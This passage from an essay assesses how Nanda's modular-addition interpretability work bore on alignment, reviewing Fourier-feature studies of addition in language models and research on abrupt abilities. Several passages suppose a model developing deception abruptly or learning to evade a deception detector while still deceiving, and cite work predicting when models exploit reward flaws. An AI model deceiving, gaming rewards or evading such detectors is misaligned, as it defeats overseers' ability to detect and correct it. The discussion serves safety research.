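The Google PAIR article provides a second test. Pearce and colleagues wanted to know how a network with ordinary ReLU neurons and no attention adds. They first practiced on a parity task whose solution they knew, training a network on 1,200 sequences of thirty ones and zeros in which only the first three digits mattered. They then trained a very small network with the circle built in, and finally found the same method in larger networks trained from scratch.

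When the team announced the article on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, one member was surprised that the solution had taken so long. Many people had been looking at the problem for 18 months, and the network was about as simple as a network can be.

The researchers studying this simpler network had more help than Nanda had in 2022. The transformer's algorithm had been public for a year, and Gromov had given exact weights for neurons that square their inputs. He had also shown in simulations, though not proved, that the same weights work with ReLU neurons if the network is wide enough. The next step still took until August 2023, which suggests that the first could have taken longer than it seems in hindsight. But the main puzzle was already solved, so there was less reason to hurry.

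Without the alignment researchers, somebody would probably still have published the algorithm within a year or two. The circles were easy to see, and physicists and statisticians routinely use Fourier transforms. The experiments that established the algorithm might have taken longer. Gromov compared the trained weights with his formula but did not test it by ablation. His group did so later in 2023, after Nanda and colleagues had published their ablations. The field might therefore have had a correct formula for some time before it had good evidence that trained transformers use it.

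### Curiosity, training and money

The claim that alignment motives produced the result also depends on why Nanda did the work. His ultimate goal was research relevant to aligning powerful AI systems, but he said that he started this project out of curiosity during a holiday and that the alignment rationale came later. When a reader called the post some of the most significant alignment work in recent years, Nanda replied that he "wouldn't personally consider this among the significant alignment work".

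He chose the problem for much the same reason an academic might, because it was puzzling and looked solvable. That rules out the simplest version of the claim, in which a question about deceptive AI led him to modular addition, but the rationale can still be a good one.

The alignment community played a larger part in equipping Nanda to solve it. He had learned to interpret transformers at Anthropic, where Olah mentored him. His funding also came from people concerned about AI risk. The post acknowledges support from the FTX regrantor program, through which a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX let selected people award grants.

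Gromov also had funding and training from a field with broader aims. The US National Science Foundation, the Sloan Foundation and the Laboratory for Physical Sciences supported his university work, and he worked in a center for condensed matter theory as well as at Meta. Both men used that field's tools on a small problem that interested them.

Concern about AI risk helped to pay for a group of people with unusual skills, and one of them applied those skills to a puzzle he enjoyed. Much of basic science works this way, and alignment funders deserve some credit for the result. But the case is weak evidence that alignment researchers choose better scientific problems than academics do, because the problem came from academic machine learning and the researcher chose it out of curiosity.

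## What alignment research got from the exchange

In a 2022 post, Nanda and Lieberum explained why studying tiny networks might matter for aligning powerful AI systems. They wrote that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly during training, and that small networks could serve as a laboratory for studying how training works. Their project had also shown that a person can reverse-engineer a trained network at all.

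The claim about reverse-engineering has held up best, since later analysts confirmed the main description of the circuit. Its value for safety depends on whether anything similar works on the models people use. The post raised the question of whether researchers could find the same kind of algorithm in large language models, especially when the models add. In his later review, Nanda thought his techniques were too specific to be much use on real models, but he still hoped the algorithm would prove relevant to how they add.

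### Waves in language models

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports waves in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Ordinary sums do not wrap around to zero, so a network has no obvious reason to put the numbers on a circle. The team, at the University of Southern California, trained the model further on word problems that add two numbers of up to 260, after which it got 99.74% of unseen problems right.

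Zhou and colleagues worked out which answer the model would have given if it had stopped after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30 the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, so the model was estimating the sum first and correcting it later. A Fourier transform separated the scores for possible answers into waves. Long waves raised the scores of all numbers close to the right answer, while short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the right answer when divided by the period. For 15 + 93, the short waves raise the scores of numbers that end in 8, and the long waves separate 108 from 98 and 118.

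To check that the model relied on these waves, the researchers filtered them out of its attention layers, its neuron layers or both.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Neurons | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The neurons therefore do most of the estimating, and attention does most of the modular addition. The errors also fit this account, because without long waves in the neuron layers, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right.

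The waves came from the model's original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design on addition alone, it reached only 94.4% accuracy and showed no short waves. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached 54.0% when trained from scratch and 100% when the researchers gave it the number embeddings of a model trained on text. In grokking experiments, by contrast, networks develop waves from training on arithmetic alone.

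Two larger models, GPT-J and Phi-2, showed similar waves without any extra training. When GPT-J got a sum wrong, it missed by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, and all of GPT-4's wrong answers missed by a multiple of 10. The researchers could not examine GPT-4's internal computations, and the pattern in its errors is weak evidence of waves, because a person who forgets to carry a one also misses by 10.

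Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested more directly whether language models use the algorithm that Nanda had found. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The researchers proposed that the models represent a number a by the values

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

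With a single period T, these values trace a helix, going around a circle while moving in one direction as the number increases. With four periods, there are four circles and a single linear direction shared by all of them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark checked this by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's internal state for that number with the helix's approximation of the state for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the real internal state and 3.09 for a polynomial approximation. The nine values of the helix therefore capture most of the information GPT-J uses about a number when it adds.

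They then traced the sum through the model. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts.

Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that all three models use Nanda's algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues had named the Clock. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the helix, because a model that represents every number as a helix would represent the answer that way too, however it computed the answer. Showing that a model uses the Clock would require finding it multiplying the waves, and they acknowledge they could not isolate that step. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama, which was by far the best of the three at addition.

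In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a different account of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and supplies the last digit, 5, as though from a memorized table. Together they give 95. As in GPT-2-XL, one process estimates the size and another finds the last digit, but the team described the second as a lookup rather than trigonometry. The two accounts may be compatible, since a number's position on a circle of period 10 determines its last digit, and a lookup could start from that position.

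When the team asked Claude how it had found the answer, it gave a different explanation, saying that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schoolchildren do. Nothing suggests that Claude was being deceptive, but the example supports Nanda's argument that developers cannot rely on a model's outputs to learn how it works.

The same lookup features were active in text with no explicit sum. In a citation, for instance, they helped predict a journal's publication year from its volume number. When the team replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

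*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama also reuses its addition circuits for tasks about cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week. The paper trained probes to find the waves that Llama uses for addition, then used those probes to change the numbers encoded in layer 18 during cyclic tasks. The model's answers changed accordingly. The waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10, so Llama was using its ordinary decimal addition even on tasks that resemble modular addition.

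According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), whether the waves appear in models trained only on addition depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens, the chunks of text it treats as single symbols. When each number is one token, a model can learn several strategies, and its representation depends on the training method. Nanda had expected Fourier algorithms to be easiest to find in models that read numbers digit by digit, but the studies found waves in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, which read small numbers whole.

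One result comes close to a practical tool. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work by Štefánik and colleagues on several families of language models. The researchers found that how closely a model's internal representation of its answer follows sine waves predicts the accuracy of its arithmetic. A developer could in principle catch errors by examining these representations, though only in arithmetic.

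The circles found in the small networks also appear in language models, but the complete algorithm may not. Two university teams, Zhou and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark, did much of the work of extending Nanda's result to larger models. But understanding addition does little for safety unless the methods also work on behavior that developers worry about.

### Sudden abilities

In the 2022 post, Nanda suggested that language models learn most of their circuits in small, abrupt jumps, which average out to a smooth loss curve. His evidence included a small transformer that learned to add five-digit numbers. Its loss fell in separate jumps, one for each digit of the answer. If deception developed this way, a model might go from never attempting it to doing it well, and developers who tested for clumsy attempts would get no warning. Nanda called this highly speculative and noted that such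 an ability might depend on many circuits and so develop gradually.

The later evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues describe a method that groups training examples by how their losses change over time. As Nanda would have expected, it found concepts that models had learned abruptly with no sign of this in the overall loss. They also report experiments in which the attention heads that copy repeated text developed gradually, and only their combined effect was abrupt. Some jumps are partly due to scoring, since a model that gradually gets more digits of an answer right can seem to improve suddenly if only a perfect answer counts.

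Barez and colleagues call grokking the setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures "most completely". They report no case of anyone using such a measure to predict a jump in a large model before it happened. In nearly all the studies of internal warning signs, researchers identified the sign after training and then looked for it in copies of the model saved earlier in training, as Nanda and colleagues had done.

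The local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity from singular learning theory, would avoid one of the weaknesses that Nanda acknowledged to Filan, because researchers can estimate it without first understanding the finished circuit. So far they have only matched its changes to events they already knew about, not used it to predict new ones.

The forecasts that do exist mostly rely on other information:

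- Snell and colleagues trained small models further on a task, which makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. From the size of this shift, they predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.
- Jones and colleagues estimated how often a model would give rare harmful answers. They extrapolated from a small sample of queries to as many as 1,000 times more.
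- Abahana and colleagues predicted when a model would start to exploit flaws in its reward, using signs such as the diversity of its answers. Their method scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

None of these methods requires knowing what algorithm the model runs. Some researchers have used internal features to predict whether further training will make a model misbehave more broadly, which is closer to what Nanda had in mind, but they did not find those features by working out a circuit.

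There is better evidence that a language model's internals can change before its performance improves, as happens in grokking. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which attention patterns that track grammar formed before the models improved on a grammar test. Suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat. In both cases, a developer who knew what to look for would have had some warning of the improvement.

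To use such a warning, the developer would have to measure the right quantity during training, decide in advance what reading is unacceptable, and then change the data or return to an earlier copy of the model. Barez and colleagues know of no published system that does all of this at scale.

As Nanda said in 2022, grokking itself probably matters little to the training of large models, because those models rarely see the same example twice. Newer evidence has not overturned this. Barez and colleagues say that general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behavior, but nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking experiments apply to large-scale training, which uses far more data and different weight decay.

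### A laboratory for training

Nanda thought the modular addition network would be good for experiments because it is easy to train and researchers can inspect its circuits. He particularly wanted someone to train a network on an interpretability measure. If developers penalized an AI system whenever a deception detector went off, the system might learn to evade the detector and go on deceiving. In a network with a known circuit, researchers could check whether training had changed the algorithm or only taught the network to evade the measure.

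Researchers have since used the laboratory for other questions. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, asked what determines how many neurons a network uses to carry out its algorithm. The team, based at ETH Zürich and other Swiss institutions, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules. All the rules that led to grokking produced a Fourier algorithm, but the number of neurons involved varied. They measured it by

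effective number of neurons = (sum of all aⱼ)² / (sum of all aⱼ²)

where aⱼ is the overall size of neuron j's outgoing weights. If all the neurons have equally large weights, the formula gives the total number of neurons. If only one has any weight, it gives 1.

Networks trained with Adam effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in their first hidden layer. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signal to be equally strong for every neuron, that number rose to about 254, while average accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The rescaled networks were more robust to the random deletion of neurons, but the networks trained without rescaling learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had barely been used before.

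Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit by deleting neurons until the network stops working. Sager and colleagues found that circuits recovered this way could differ several-fold in size between training setups, even though the algorithm was the same. A small circuit therefore does not necessarily indicate a simple algorithm. Sager and colleagues could establish this only because earlier researchers had already worked out the algorithm.

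*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses modular arithmetic and artificial languages to study how models transfer what they learn from one language to another. It checks the mechanism by discarding everything in the neurons' output except the average and five wave components. The model still solved the problems, and it needed those components to do so. Nanda and colleagues had used the same kind of test in 2023, and modular addition later became a test case for checking interpretations with proofs.

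This work gave alignment researchers a problem with a known answer for testing new methods. But these studies are about learning in general, and neither trained a network against an interpretability tool, which was the experiment most clearly connected to deception.

### New researchers

Nanda thought a large part of the work's impact was drawing people into mechanistic interpretability. He reported that at least one researcher he had supervised at the MATS training program (formerly SERI MATS) said the work had led him to enter the field. Nanda also often met people who had discussed the paper or knew him from it. He described it as one of the first two mechanistic interpretability papers at a top machine learning conference, where he thought it had attracted a lot of interest.

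This evidence is thin, consisting of one newcomer and some general impressions reported by a researcher who says the paper helped his own career. The citation figures add little, since researchers can cite a paper without changing fields. The course material on grokking mostly reached people who had already decided to study alignment, and any of them might have entered the field through another paper.

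Drawing more people into mechanistic interpretability would not necessarily have been good for alignment. Nanda thought it plausible that the alignment community was already putting too much of its effort into the field. He still favored growing it, partly because many people join for reasons unrelated to alignment and would not otherwise be doing other safety work. But people who come for the puzzles may also choose their next problem without much regard for safety.

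### Nanda's later assessment

In the same review, Nanda called the paper one of the coolest pieces of research he had done, but said that people often overrated it. He said they were too interested in the algorithm and in grokking, when its main achievement was showing that reverse-engineering is possible. He also said they underestimated how much harder it is to interpret a real language model, even one with a single layer.

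Nanda judged algorithmic toy problems "largely played out". The first successful example showed that a trained network can contain an algorithm that a person can recover, and further examples add less. His ultimate aim is to reverse-engineer advanced AI. He considered small language models decent stand-ins for it, but not networks trained on arithmetic, unless someone designs a task that captures a specific property of real models.

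Neel Nanda, the researcher best known for the modular addition project, now leads work with a different aim. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind turned to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Barez and colleagues associate this approach with safety interventions developed on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problem. They contrast it with ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms. The modular addition project was closer to the ambitious kind.

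The field still pursues complete explanations despite the change of direction. Barez and colleagues include both approaches among six current ones, and they continue to use grokking as their main example of a progress measure. That choice also supports Nanda's doubts, because more than three years after his paper, the most complete demonstration still came from networks that do arithmetic, and nobody had matched it on a language model.
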